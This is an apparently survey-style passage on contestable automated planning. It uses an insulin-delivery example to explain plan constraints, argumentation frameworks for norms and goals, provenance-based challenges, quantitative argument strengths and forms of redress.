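G′ = G ∪ {has_done(Tom, pallet 2, shelf 6)}

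The new goal becomes true only when Tom loads pallet 2 at shelf 6, so every plan that reaches G′ contains that action. Every such plan also solves the original problem, because G′ includes the original goals.

The new plan takes 23.502 time units. Jerry has to wait beside shelf 6 with pallet 1 until Tom has left with pallet 2. The user learns that Tom could load the pallet, but that the whole job would take about 3.5 units longer.

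To remove an action, the compilation includes among the goals a statement that is true at the start and that the action would make permanently false. In the warehouse, Tom's last action is to drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2, which looks pointless because its work is finished. Without this move, the plan again takes 23.502 units because Tom would block Jerry at shelf 1.

The street rule calls for one of the timing compilations. It gives the bridge drive an extra precondition and adds a timed fact that makes the precondition true only within a chosen window, here from noon onwards. The van could then reach the clinic by the bridge at 12:40 at the earliest, which misses the deadline, so the planner has to choose the highway. (The model treats the drive as a single action, so the van would have to wait at the depot until noon even if it needed some time to reach the street. With a 12:00 deadline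 this makes no difference.)

If the service obeys the rule, the insulin arrives at 11:50 instead of 11:20, which is still ten minutes before the deadline. Unless somebody needs it sooner, the service has little reason to reject the resident's objection.

### What a constraint can and cannot change

A constraint can only rule out plans, so it cannot add the motorcycle courier if the planning model has no action for one. Krarup and colleagues require the user and the planner to share a vocabulary of actions and objects.

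A planner may also meet a constraint in a way that defeats the constraint's purpose. When Krarup and colleagues required the robot Tom to set up shelf 4, it did so, but the rest of the plan continued as before and the shelf went unused. They then wrote a stricter compilation in which the action had to contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan, which took 29.003 units, Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picked it up again. The user would still not know whether shelf 4 could be useful. Krarup and colleagues suggest that finding out would probably require replanning repeatedly, excluding another redundant action each time.

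The new plan can also be better than the old one, because planners often stop at a good plan instead of searching for the best. On one hard problem about stacking crates, the original plan took about 256 time units, and a randomly generated question led to a plan about 85 units shorter. This is a good reason to let people question plans even when they have no specific fault to report.

The method increases planning time moderately. Krarup and colleagues took three standard planning domains with four problems each, and generated ten random questions of every type for each problem, 840 in all. For each problem, the median increase in planning time was below four seconds. The largest increase was 117.4 seconds, for a question that removed an action. For 86 questions, the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems and six for the hardest. Questions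 that removed an action caused the most failures, 30 out of 120, perhaps because some of the actions were essential.

None of those 86 problems was provably unsolvable. If the planner finds no alternative within three minutes, one may still exist, so the service should report to the challenger how long the planner searched.

In another experiment, Krarup and colleagues added up to twelve constraints, one at a time, to each of 30 problems and gave the planner five minutes per attempt. It solved 20 of the problems with all twelve constraints in place. When it failed, the cause was usually one difficult constraint rather than a gradual slowdown. A dialogue of several questions therefore seems feasible for problems of this size, although a determined critic's questions may be harder or easier than random ones.

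### Leaving out a step without planning again

When there is no time to plan again, or a new plan would need a lengthy safety approval, a supervisor may have to decide whether to carry on without one of the steps. In *Argumentation for Evaluative Explanations of PDDL Plans*, Collins (2023) describes a program that extracts a plan's causal links and represents them as nested arguments. If someone removes an action, or it fails, the arguments that depend on it fail too.

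In Collins's example, two warehouse robots have to deliver four packages, and robot 1 fails to pick up package 4. Of the plan's 14 actions, the failure invalidates only one other, the delivery of that package, because robot 2 carries the other three. The program then uses an argument scheme called "When to Intervene" to advise the supervisor. The scheme's critical questions are which goals the fault affects, whether the system recommends intervention for such a fault, whether the user can see the fault, and whether the robot sent a fault signal. One version of the scheme recommends intervention only if the fault affects both packages 1 and 2 or both packages 3 and 4. Here it affects only package 4, so the program advises leaving the robot as it is.

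This gives the supervisor an assessment of the decision as well as a list of its consequences, whereas striking an element out of a provenance record gives only the list. The quality of the assessment depends on the premises in the scheme. If package 4 contains insulin, a rule that counts packages in pairs leads to bad advice, and a challenger should object to the rule. Collins intends domain experts to write and adjust such rules, which at least makes them easy to find and change.

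The program does not look for substitutes. If the supervisor deletes the bridge drive from the van's plan, the delivery fails, and the supervisor has to think of the highway unaided. Collins timed the extraction on benchmark problems and found no significant difference between the smallest and largest problems.

### Who does which job

Many disputed alternatives concern who should do a job rather than how to do it. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) uses arguments to explain schedules that assign jobs to identical machines, where the goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. In its running example, the machines are nurses. The delivery service could model its vans the same way.

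Suppose two vans have to make three deliveries, A, B and C, which take 50, 30 and 20 minutes. Each possible assignment of a delivery to a van is an argument, so there are six arguments, from "van 1 does A" to "van 2 does C". Two arguments attack each other if they give the same delivery to different vans.

| Delivery | Time | Arguments that attack each other |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 minutes | "van 1 does A" and "van 2 does A" |
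| B | 30 minutes | "van 1 does B" and "van 2 does B" |
| C | 20 minutes | "van 1 does C" and "van 2 does C" |

A schedule is feasible if every delivery has exactly one van. Čyras and colleagues prove that the feasible schedules correspond exactly to the stable extensions, which are conflict-free sets of arguments that attack every argument outside them. If a user gives A to both vans, the set contains two arguments that attack each other. If the user forgets B, nothing in the set attacks "van 1 does B" or "van 2 does B". In both cases the program can identify the delivery that causes the problem. Eight of the 64 possible sets of arguments are stable, one for each way of dividing three deliveries between two vans. The grounded extension can't represent a schedule here, because it is empty when every argument has an attacker, and a schedule has to include every delivery.

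A feasible schedule can still be a poor one. Finding the best schedule takes too long for large problems, so Čyras and colleagues check two conditions that every optimal schedule meets. Both conditions apply to the jobs on a machine that finishes last. Let C₁ be the finishing time of that machine, C₂ the finishing time of another, p the length of a job on the first machine and q the length of a shorter job on the second.

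| Test | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single exchange | C₁ − C₂ ≤ p | Moving the job would not help |
| Pairwise exchange | C₁ − C₂ ≤ p − q | Swapping the two jobs would not help |

Suppose the service gives A and C to van 1 and B to van 2. Van 1 finishes after 70 minutes and van 2 after 30, a difference of 40. Delivery C takes 20 minutes, which is less than this difference, so the schedule fails the single exchange test. Moving C to van 2 would let both vans finish after 50 minutes. The schedule also fails the pairwise test for A and B, because A takes 50 − 30 = 20 minutes longer than B, which is also less than 40. Swapping A and B would also let both vans finish after 50 minutes.

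With three jobs and two vans, the pairwise test never finds a fault that the single test misses, but with four jobs it can. If one van has jobs of 50 and 40 minutes and the other has two of 30, the vans finish after 90 and 60 minutes. Moving one job from the first van to the second would not help, but if the 50-minute job were swapped for a 30-minute one, both vans would be done after 80 minutes.

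Čyras and colleagues express these tests as arguments by modifying the attacks for the schedule in question, so that its set of arguments is stable only if the schedule passes both tests. For the single test, one can delete the attack of "van 1 does C" on "van 2 does C". The set then fails to attack an argument outside it, "van 2 does C", which is the improvement the user should consider. For the pairwise test, one can add an attack between the two assignments that should be swapped, so that the set contains a conflict.

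A user can also fix decisions in advance, for example that a sick nurse does no jobs or that a volunteer does a particular job. If the street rule exempted electric vans and only van 2 were electric, the service could rule out van 1 for a delivery in that street. The program would then check whether a proposed schedule follows that decision.

Checking a given schedule takes little computing time even for large problems. But a schedule can pass both tests without being optimal, so a better one may exist even if a challenger finds no fault this way. The model also judges schedules only by how early they finish. A driver who complains about always getting the longest delivery would receive a correct explanation of why the schedule finishes early, which does not address the complaint.

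### Rules that conflict with goals

Writing the street rule as a constraint makes it absolute. But a driver may break a traffic rule in an emergency and accept the fine, and a planner that cannot represent this will reject plans that many people would consider right. *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2019) treats rules as norms that a plan may violate if there is a good enough reason.

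In the model of Shams and colleagues, a norm is an obligation or a prohibition. It specifies which action triggers it, which action it requires or forbids, and how long after the trigger it applies. A goal is a state that has to hold throughout a certain period. Because both norms and goals are timed, two requirements that look contradictory may be compatible in one plan and conflict in another. Shams and colleagues distinguish five types of conflict.

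| Conflict between | When it arises |
|---|---|
| Two goals | They need contradictory states at overlapping times |
| A goal and an obligation | The required action undoes something that the goal needs, and could only end during the goal's period |
| A goal and a prohibition | The forbidden action would provide something that the goal needs, at a time when the goal needs it |
| Two obligations | The two actions cannot overlap, and one of them occupies the entire time allowed for starting the other |
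| An obligation and a prohibition | The same action is forbidden for the entire time allowed for starting it |

For each plan, the program builds an argumentation framework with one argument for following the plan, one for each goal that some plan can achieve, and one for each norm that the plan triggers. A goal's argument attacks the plan's argument if the plan fails to achieve the goal, and a norm's argument attacks it if the plan violates the norm. The arguments for conflicting goals and norms attack each other.

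The argument for a plan doesn't attack any other argument. It can survive an attack from a norm the plan violates only if some other argument defeats that norm, so in effect every violation needs a justification. Shams and colleagues illustrate their method with an earthquake, where the planner must keep a hospital running and set up a camp for survivors. One norm requires the responders to stop distributing water soon after they detect contamination. In one plan, they stop several steps too late, although no other goal or norm prevented them from acting in time. No other argument attacks the argument for that norm, so the program rejects the plan.

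An attack succeeds unless its target is strictly preferred to the attacker. Shams and colleagues call a plan justified if its argument belongs to at least one preferred extension. They do not use the grounded extension, because it would leave every unresolved conflict undecided and a planner has to act.

When several plans are justified, the program compares the goals they achieve and then, if these are equally good, the norms they violate. One plan's goals are better than another's if, for every goal that only the second plan achieves, the first achieves a more important goal that the second does not. If the stated preferences are not enough to compare all the plans this way, the program counts the goals each plan achieves. It compares violated norms similarly.

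In the earthquake example, Shams and colleagues report that, without preferences, the best plan achieves both goals and violates one norm. When they rank a ban on stopping the water supply above the hospital goal, the best plan gives up that goal and obeys every norm. The details need some caution, because the ban should help a hospital that needs water. The ban and the goal do not conflict under the paper's own definition, but they are treated as conflicting in the example.

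### Two goals and one rule

Suppose the clinic adds that a patient needs a dose at 11:30. There are now two goals and one norm:

- G1: there is insulin at the clinic by 12:00
- G2: there is insulin at the clinic by 11:30
- N: no van uses the residential street before noon

The bridge plan achieves both goals but violates N, while the highway plan complies with N but achieves only G1. Only the bridge would get the insulin there by 11:30, so G2 and N conflict and attack each other in both frameworks. N also attacks the bridge plan, and G2 attacks the highway plan.

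With no preferences, the framework for the bridge plan has two preferred extensions, {bridge plan, G1, G2} and {G1, N}. The framework for the highway plan also has two, {highway plan, G1, N} and {G1, G2}. Each plan belongs to one of its framework's preferred extensions, so both are justified.

Suppose N now ranks above G2. G2's attack on N then fails, but N still attacks G2 and the bridge plan. The bridge plan's only extension is {G1, N}, which excludes it, and the highway plan's only extension is {highway plan, G1, N}, which includes it. If G2 ranks above N, the results are reversed.

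| Preference | Bridge plan | Highway plan | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Justified | Justified | Bridge, if the program compares goals before norms |
| N above G2 | Not justified | Justified | Highway |
| G2 above N | Justified | Not justified | Bridge |

In the top row, where no preference is stated, the bridge wins because it achieves one more goal and the program compares plans on goals before norms. Shams and colleagues point out that these two steps can be swapped, which would make the highway win. If the delivery service has never considered which should come first, the van's route depends on a default that a programmer chose.

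Once either preference is in place, no two arguments defeat each other, and the grounded extension gives the same results as the preferred one. The choice between cautious and permissive semantics therefore matters only until someone settles the conflict.

In this formalism, actions rather than clock times trigger norms, so a modeller would have to write the street rule as a ban on starting the bridge drive within 80 minutes of the end of loading. If loading ends at 10:40, the ban correctly ends at 12:00, but if loading takes 25 minutes instead of 10, the ban lasts until 12:15. A dummy action that ends at a fixed time would avoid this.

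The definition of a conflict between a goal and a prohibition is also too broad for this case. Taken literally, it makes N conflict with G1 as well, because driving over the bridge would get insulin to the clinic by noon, and the definition does not check whether another action would too. The highway plan achieves G1 and obeys N, yet its framework would contain a conflict between the two. The case above therefore includes a conflict only where the forbidden action is the only way to reach the goal. Anyone who implements the method for plans with real alternatives would need a similar correction.

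### Values and joint plans

The resident may care less about the rule than about its purpose, such as quiet or the safety of children in the street. Atkinson and Bench-Capon developed an argument scheme for practical reasoning that includes such purposes. In this scheme, the reason for an action is that, in the present circumstances, it leads to new circumstances that achieve a goal, and the goal promotes some value. The scheme's main critical questions test each of these elements.

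| Element | In the bridge plan | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | The van is loaded and the bridge is open | Are the circumstances as described? |
| Action | Drive over the bridge at 10:40 | Would another action achieve the same? |
| New circumstances | The insulin is at the clinic at 11:20 | Would the action really have this result? |
| Goal | Insulin at the clinic by 12:00 | Does the result achieve the goal? |
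| Value | Patients' health | Does the goal promote the value? Does the action harm another value? |

The resident can use two of these questions. Driving a van through the street makes it less safe for its residents, and the highway would also get the insulin to the clinic by noon. If noon is early enough, taking the highway protects the patients' health without this harm, so nobody has to decide whether health or safety matters more. But if a dose is due at 11:30, the highway is too slow, and the outcome depends on how someone ranks one patient's health against the safety of the street.

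Toniolo, Norman and Sycara (2011), in *Argumentation Schemes for Collaborative Planning*, adapt the scheme to teams whose members have their own goals, plans and norms. One member proposes an action and gives its preconditions, its effects and the goal it serves. The others check the proposal against their own plans, using three critical questions:

- Is the action possible alongside the other actions in the plan? It is not if, for example, it destroys a precondition of an action that takes place at the same time.
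- Does it respect the plan's causal links? It does not if it undoes something that one action produces and a later action needs.
- Does a norm regulate the action or the states of the world it involves?

In their example, a travel agency wants to send customers by train from A to B, where they will catch a bus into the mountains. When the train company rejects the proposal, the agency explains that the customers have to catch the bus in B. The company replies that it will divert the train to another town at that time because of work on the line, and defends the diversion with a norm that obliges it to divert trains when there is work on a single-track section. The agency has no further argument, so it withdraws the proposal and plans a trip without the train.

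Such an exchange can reveal conflicts that neither party could see in its own plan. Suppose the clinic switches off its only medicine fridge for cleaning from 11:10 to 11:40. Insulin that came over the bridge at 11:20 could not be refrigerated on arrival, but a van on the highway would arrive after the fridge is back on. The delivery service cannot know about the cleaning until the clinic mentions it, and the first critical question gives the clinic a reason to do so.

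The protocol favours existing plans over new proposals. If the parties do not agree, the one who made the proposal has to give way, even if the other could change its plan more easily. None of the three questions is about whether a norm is justified, so the agency cannot argue that the company should suspend its rule for a day. The adapted scheme also leaves out values. The resident could cite the street rule, but if the town had no such rule, the resident could not argue from the safety of the street. It would be better for a contestable planner to keep values in the scheme and add the questions about joint plans.

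### Priorities that change during planning

The methods above rank goals, norms or values, but a planner may also need to rank pieces of information. In *Defeasible Argumentation-based Epistemic Planning with Preferences*, Teze, Godo and Simari (2025) study epistemic planning, which takes account of what the planner knows and believes. In the earlier work they build on, either the effect of an earlier action or the conclusion of an argument can satisfy a precondition. In their example, a robot receives a food delivery. The arrival of a box is a reason to believe that the ordered food is there, but the wrong food in the box is a reason to believe that it isn't.

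When such arguments conflict, the planner needs a priority to decide between them. According to Teze and colleagues, most argumentation-based planning systems cannot change their priorities while constructing a plan. Their framework attaches conditional expressions to the actions, and these select the priority for the situation. The delivery service could specify that a map entry less than a day old outranks a telephone report, which in turn outranks an older entry. A resident's report that the bridge is closed would then defeat a three-day-old entry but not one from this morning.

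A fixed ranking of sources would have to treat both cases alike. The conditional version is closer to how a sensible dispatcher would judge, and it gives challengers something more precise to dispute. They might accept that fresh maps deserve priority but argue that a day is too long for road closures. This flexibility also makes plans harder to check. Teze and colleagues discuss interferences that can arise from these conditional expressions. If the depot downloaded a new map while the van was loading, for example, the new priority could undermine an argument that a later step depends on.

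### Who may set the preference

In the case of the patient's dose, no one disputes the facts. The van can reach the clinic by 11:30 only if it breaks the street rule, so the choice of route depends on whether G2 ranks above N. Argumentation can isolate this preference so that the clinic and the resident need not argue about maps and driving times, but it cannot determine which ranking is right.

The clinic and the resident could argue about the preference itself, and the survey by Teze and colleagues mentions a formalism for reasoning about preferences between arguments. The clinic would argue that medical need outranks traffic rules, and the resident that a rule with exceptions for every urgent delivery protects nobody. These arguments attack each other, so without a further preference the grounded extension contains neither. That further preference could be disputed in the same way, so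 eventually a person or body with the necessary authority has to decide.

Presumably the town that made the street rule decides whether it can be waived. The clinic can provide evidence of how badly the patient needs the dose, but it cannot waive a traffic rule. The delivery service cannot waive it either, although its programmers control the ranking in the software. Shams and colleagues note that norms may conflict because they come from different authorities, each regulating a different part of an agent's behaviour. It may then be unclear who is entitled to rank them, and the service would have to ask before letting the planner choose.

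The service should therefore record who set each preference, when, and on what authority, as carefully as it records a map entry. A challenger who loses because N ranks above G2 could then see whether the town had decided on that ranking or a programmer had assumed it. If the town exempts urgent medical deliveries, the van can take the bridge. Otherwise it takes the highway, and the clinic has to find the 11:30 dose somewhere else.

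## Settling a challenge and revising the plan

The dispute over the 11:30 dose needed someone with the authority to decide whether a patient's needs outweighed a street rule. But whether a barrier blocks the bridge is a question of fact, which evidence can settle if the delivery service has a way to revise the plan based on it. Provenance records supply the premises of the arguments and the grounds for attacking them, and argumentation determines which conclusions to accept.

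### Provenance as a reason to believe

*Supporting Reasoning with Different Types of Evidence in Intelligence Analysis* (Toniolo, Norman and colleagues, 2015) describes the closest precedent, CISpaces, a program that helps intelligence analysts choose between competing explanations of an event. An analyst places claims and pieces of information in a workspace and links them, using a Pro-link for support and a Con-link for an objection. Each item carries its provenance in the PROV format. CISpaces converts the diagram into an argumentation framework, computes the preferred extensions, and marks every claim as supported, unsupported or undecided in each of them. An analyst with two incompatible explanations sees one version of the diagram for each explanation and a cautious version in which both are undecided.

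CISpaces has a special argument scheme for provenance. Applied to a piece of information p, it has three premises and a conclusion:

- p is about some activity, entity or fact.
- The provenance of p contains a certain pattern of entities, activities and agents.
- This pattern is a reason to believe p.
- Therefore, p may plausibly be true.

A pattern is a piece of a provenance graph with blanks to fill in, such as "someone generated this report from that sample". The scheme has four critical questions, which also apply to the belief that the bridge is open.

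| Critical question | For the belief that the bridge is open |
|---|---|
| Is p consistent with other information? | No, the resident's photograph shows a barrier |
| Does evidence support p? | Only the map |
| Does the provenance contain a reason not to believe p? | Yes, the map is three days old |
| Is something missing that the provenance should contain? | Perhaps the name of whoever last inspected the bridge |

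If the analyst decides that the provenance contains a reason for doubt, or lacks something it should contain, CISpaces adds a Con-link. The link attacks the premise that the pattern is a reason to believe p, rather than p itself.

The running example is an outbreak of illness in an invented city called Kish. In the version in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023), one claim is that the emergency services may be using local water. The claim comes from a crisis report that is a year old, according to its timestamp in the provenance graph. The analyst therefore rejects the claim, which changes the possible explanations of the whole situation. One of the remaining explanations no longer accounts for why people are ill, so anyone who favours it has to investigate further.

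The 2015 paper reports only informal feedback from professional analysts, who thought CISpaces would be useful for training and for recording how they reached a conclusion. For the 2023 paper, six analysts from Britain and the United States watched a ten-minute video of the program and answered 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions. Most of their ratings were favourable, but one analyst expected drawing the diagrams to make the work take ten times as long. The analysts did not use CISpaces themselves in this study, so it does not show whether the program would help them reach better conclusions.

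CISpaces also does not select a single option. Analysts can work without this step because they can report two possible explanations to their superiors, but a planner has to choose one road for a van.

### Checking claims before they enter the record

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, combines arguments with provenance for decisions that an authority may later have to defend, such as whether someone is eligible for a public benefit. A language model drafts an argument graph of claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, inferences and statements of uncertainty. A separate program with fixed rules checks the draft, and only a graph that passes enters the official record. PROV relations link the graph to its evidence, the model calls that produced it, and the people who edited or approved it.

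The program makes five checks. The table applies them to a graph that recommends the bridge.

| Check | Requirement | For the bridge plan |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Every claim has evidence, or a label marking it as an assumption that a person must approve | Passes, because the map supports the claim that the bridge is open |
| Admissibility | The evidence comes from an authorised source | Passes, unless the service excludes old road data |
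| Coverage | All required steps are present | Passes if the graph covers the road, the stock and the deadline |
| Contradiction | Conflicts appear openly as attacks | Fails if the graph contains both the map's claim and the resident's but no attack between them |
| Provenance | For anything a model wrote, the record lists the model and prompt versions, the retrieved documents and any human edits | Passes if the record is complete |

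When a check fails, the program reports which requirement the draft violates. The system can then retrieve other evidence, have the model write a new draft, or ask a person to correct the draft. The program then checks the result again.

Moghaddam evaluates the design by reasoning about it and working through examples. If the program works as specified, no claim can enter the record without either evidence or a visible label as an assumption. The evidence requirement guarantees only that a claim links to an authorised source. None of the five checks establishes that the source supports the claim, or that it is right. Moghaddam did not measure errors, running time or the effect on users.

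The contradiction check would force the resident's objection into the graph, where an auditor could find it. But it would not decide between the photograph and the map. That requires an argumentation semantics such as Dung's, and Moghaddam leaves contested decisions to future work.

### The insulin case from start to finish

The dispute over the bridge involves three possible arguments:

- A1: The van should take the bridge, because the map lists it as open.
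- A2: The bridge is closed, because the resident's photograph shows a barrier across it.
- A3: The photograph is old, so it does not show what the bridge is like now.

A2 attacks the premise of A1, and A3 would attack A2. If the service could establish A3, the grounded extension would be {A1, A3}, and the van would take the bridge. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which proposes a formal language for scientific work by AI agents, gives a similar example from peer review. A reviewer objects that two methods were tested under different conditions. The author produces records showing that the reviewer had consulted an outdated protocol, so the objection fails and the original argument stands again.

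Here, however, the dispatcher looks up the photograph in the record and finds that the resident took it at 09:50 today. A3 therefore has a false premise and cannot be constructed. Without A3, A2 has no attacker, and the grounded extension is {A2}.

This result assumes that A1 does not attack A2 in return. If it did, both would be undecided, so the service needs a rule that a recent observation outranks an older map entry. The provenance record supplies the dates needed to apply this rule, and it also rules out A3.

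The service can now revise the plan:

1. It withdraws the statement "the bridge is open" from the initial state. The planner treats the missing statement as false.
2. The bridge plan loses its support, because the drive no longer meets its precondition and every environment of the plan relied on that statement.
3. The planner runs again and finds the highway route, with arrival at 11:50.
4. The service records the new plan, with links to the traffic sensor, the photograph and the dispatcher who accepted the challenge.

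The argument for the new plan is that the van should take the highway because the sensor shows it as open. Nobody has attacked this argument, so it belongs to the new grounded extension, but it can be challenged just as A1 could.

An undated photograph would have made the case harder, because the dispatcher could neither prove nor disprove A3. The result would depend on whether the service presumes undated photographs to be old or recent. The last critical question in CISpaces, about what is missing from the provenance, would at least alert the dispatcher to the missing date. In practice, the dispatcher could ask the resident to take another picture.

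### Graded strengths

Dung's theory accepts an argument, rejects it or leaves it undecided. Quantitative argumentation instead gives each argument a numerical strength. An argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1 for how credible it is by itself. Attackers lower this score and supporters raise it to produce the final strength.

One common rule for calculating the strength is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It first compares the attackers with the supporters:

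D = ∏(1 − a) − ∏(1 − s)

Here a stands for the strength of each attacker and s for the strength of each supporter, and a product with no factors equals 1. If D is negative, the attackers are stronger, and an argument with base score B has a final strength of B + B × D. If D is positive, its final strength is B + (1 − B) × D. The result is always between 0 and 1.

Take the claim that the bridge is open, with the map's confidence of 0.6 as its base score, and suppose that the photograph has a strength of 0.8. Then

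D = (1 − 0.8) − 1 = −0.8

strength = 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12

Suppose that a driver now reports having crossed the bridge yesterday evening, which supports the claim with a strength of 0.5. This gives

D = (1 − 0.8) − (1 − 0.5) = −0.3

strength = 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42

The highway's 0.9 is higher than either result, so a planner that picks the better-supported road takes the highway both times. If the service instead accepts any road above a threshold and then takes the fastest, a threshold of 0.5 excludes the bridge, but at 0.4 the driver's report would make it acceptable again.

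The choice of rule also changes the results for the same numbers. Another common rule, called quadratic energy, subtracts the attackers' strengths from the supporters' and uses a curve that dampens small differences.

| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Map and photograph | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Map, photograph and driver | 0.42 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.5 and the driver's report included, the van can take the bridge under quadratic energy but not under DF-QuAD. The two sides could agree on every fact and score and still get different answers by using different rules, so the service has to choose one rule before a dispute begins and tell challengers which one it uses.

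The strengths are also not probabilities. The driver and the resident may both be telling the truth, since someone could have closed the bridge overnight. Yesterday's crossing therefore gives little reason to doubt this morning's barrier, but DF-QuAD still uses it to raise the claim's strength from 0.12 to 0.42.

### Finding the relation that matters

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) studies frameworks that can represent this difference. Every attack or support has a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength of the argument it comes from. A base score represents how much someone believes an argument in advance, and a weight represents how relevant the argument is to the one it attacks or supports. The service could therefore fully believe the driver's report and still give it little weight.

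For a single relation, halving the weight has the same effect as halving the strength of the argument behind it. The two differ when an argument is used more than once. If the photograph also counts against tomorrow's deliveries over the bridge, lowering its base score weakens every objection based on it, while lowering the weight of one relation weakens only that objection.

Yin and colleagues define the contestability problem as finding weights that give a chosen argument a desired strength. They first measure how sensitive the strength is to each weight. In the bridge example, let w be the weight of the photograph's attack and v the weight of the driver's support. As long as the attack is stronger than the support, the claim that the bridge is open has the strength

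0.6 − 0.48w + 0.3v

With both weights at 1, this is 0.42, as before. The sensitivity of the result is −0.48 to w and 0.3 to v, so a small change to w affects it 1.6 times as much as an equal change to v. Yin and colleagues call these sensitivities relation attributions. Raising a weight would strengthen the claim if its attribution is positive and weaken it if negative.

Suppose the clinic wants to know what would bring the bridge up to the 0.5 threshold. The driver's support already has its full weight, so only the photograph's attack can change. It would have to fall from 1 to 0.83, or to 0.21 without the driver's report. So if the service accepts the driver's report at full weight, a fairly small doubt about the photograph's relevance is enough to reopen the bridge. The clinic should first check when the driver crossed.

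Changing the weights can only move the strength between 0.12, when the attack counts fully and the support is ignored, and 0.8, when the reverse is true. Yin and colleagues prove that every value between these limits is attainable. Calculating the limits first shows whether new weights could produce the result a user wants. In their example, a recommender system rates a film at 0.827, and a user would prefer 0.3. Removing acting, the most influential criterion, lowers the rating only to 0.802, and the published figures imply that no choice of weights could bring it below 0.77. The user would have to dispute the film's base score instead.

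For larger graphs, a program changes each weight slightly, recalculates the strength, and uses the changes in strength to adjust all the weights together. It repeats this until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. Yin and colleagues tested the program on randomly generated graphs and chose a target halfway between the two limits, so a solution always existed. The program found one every time, though it sometimes needed a new starting point. The average time was below 1.5 seconds for graphs with 10 to 100 arguments and reached 12.5 seconds for denser graphs with up to 904 relations. Yin and colleagues leave real applications and user studies to future work.

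The mathematical guarantees are weaker than the test results suggest. Yin and colleagues prove their main results only for graphs without cycles, so the proofs don't cover a map and a photograph that attack each other. They also don't guarantee that an attribution keeps its sign when a relation affects the claim by several paths, which can easily happen if arguments share sources. The photograph's attribution jumps from −0.48 to −0.32 where attack and support balance, although they treat DF-QuAD as differentiable everywhere. This jump is unlikely to cause problems for the program, which works with small numerical steps, but anyone who shows the attributions to users should know about it.

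A more serious worry is that the method starts from the result someone wants. A dispatcher who prefers the bridge could use it to find the smallest cut to the photograph's weight that would let the plan send the van across, even though the bridge would still be closed. Attributions are useful for deciding what to investigate, but a change to a weight needs its own justification, such as evidence that the photograph shows a different bridge.

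### Where the scores come from

The worked example took the map's base score from the provenance record but assumed one for the photograph. Yin and colleagues suggest extracting base scores from reviews for a film recommender, and they drew them at random for their experiments, but neither method would be suitable for a medical delivery.

A service could derive scores from past accuracy. If it checked 100 map entries that were three days old and found 60 of them correct, 0.6 would be a reasonable score for the next three-day-old entry. The map company could then dispute the sample, for instance because the service checked only roads with construction work.

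Another possibility is to ask more people. CISpaces lets analysts put a question to a crowd and estimates how likely each answer is from the number of reports. For a question with two possible answers, the formula is

(reports for the answer + 1) / (all reports + 2)

If three residents report that the bridge is closed and nobody reports that it is open, the estimate is 4/5 = 0.8. A single report would give 2/3, or about 0.67. The formula treats everyone as equally reliable, although Toniolo and colleagues mention that one could adjust for reliability and location. It also treats the reports as separate observations, so if all three residents saw the same picture online, it would count three observations when the service has only one.

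Anyone with evidence about a source should be able to challenge its base score. The resident could cite earlier reports that turned out to be right, and the map company could cite its record of accuracy. The threshold and the calculation rule affect every delivery, so the clinic or an inspectorate should be able to contest them without waiting for a van to take a wrong route. Nobody should set a score after seeing which route it favours. If the service has no score for a new kind of source, someone who does not know the proposed routes could assign one.

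### Kinds of redress

A successful challenge can change the current plan, the planning model or both. An unsuccessful one still needs an answer.

| Response | In the delivery | When it fits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the plan | Keep the loading step and replace only the drive | The fault affects a small part, or time is short | A better plan may exist |
| Plan again | Correct the initial state and run the planner | The fault may affect many steps | The source of the error remains |
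| Correct the model | Mark the bridge as closed in the database, or reject old road data | The error would affect other plans | The van may already have a faulty plan |
| Refuse with reasons | Keep the bridge plan because the photograph is three weeks old | The grounds fail | The challenger may have further evidence |

Repairing the plan and planning again give the same result for one van with two steps, but the difference matters if the depot has twenty deliveries. A repair sends one van by another road, while a new plan might save time overall by reassigning half the deliveries, which would disturb drivers and customers who had no part in the dispute.

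Leofante and colleagues describe redress that ranges from adding an exception to a rule to retraining a model. In their loan example, the bank could stop counting parental leave as a career break. The delivery service could similarly add a rule to the planner that road data must be no more than a day old. This prevents similar errors on other roads, whereas marking one bridge as closed in the database does not. A conventional planner will apply the corrected rule on every later run, but a language model might not.

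A stricter rule may also leave the planner with no route to some clinics if the service has recent data for only a few roads. Before adopting the rule, the service should run it on past deliveries and count how many would have failed.

Corrections can also go out of date. The photograph proves that the bridge was closed at 09:50 today. If the service enters the closure without an expiry date, its vans may still take the highway a month after the bridge reopens. The correction needs a source and a date, like the map entry it replaces.

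The service should keep the old entry too, or nobody will be able to reconstruct why the planner first chose the bridge. *Symposium* (2026) proposes shared records for AI agents that do scientific research. An agent that finds a source incomplete publishes a new version, and both versions remain in the record under their publishers' names. A planning service would also have to mark the new version as current, or the planner could read the old one again.

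Revising a plan can remove parts that nobody disputed. *ArgRE* (2026) uses Dung's semantics to resolve conflicts between software agents that negotiate the requirements for a new system. Each accepted requirement can be traced through the arguments defending it to the goal behind it. In five case studies, however, coverage of compliance requirements was 84.7%, compared with 98.2% for a version without the argumentation layer, mainly because the layer dropped intermediate proposals once later ones had replaced them. If the rejected bridge plan included a call to tell the clinic when to expect the van, the highway plan should still include that call.

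When the service rejects a challenge, it should state which argument defeated the challenge and what evidence would change the result. If the photograph were three weeks old, the service could tell the resident that A3 had defeated A2 and that a picture from today would reopen the case. This is much more useful than replying that the route has been reviewed. The resident may also need someone else to appeal to. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), on what a record of a decision must preserve, points out that people cannot contest a rule or input that nobody recorded, but that even a sufficient record does not give them a right to contest the decision or a procedure for doing so.

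### False and malicious challenges

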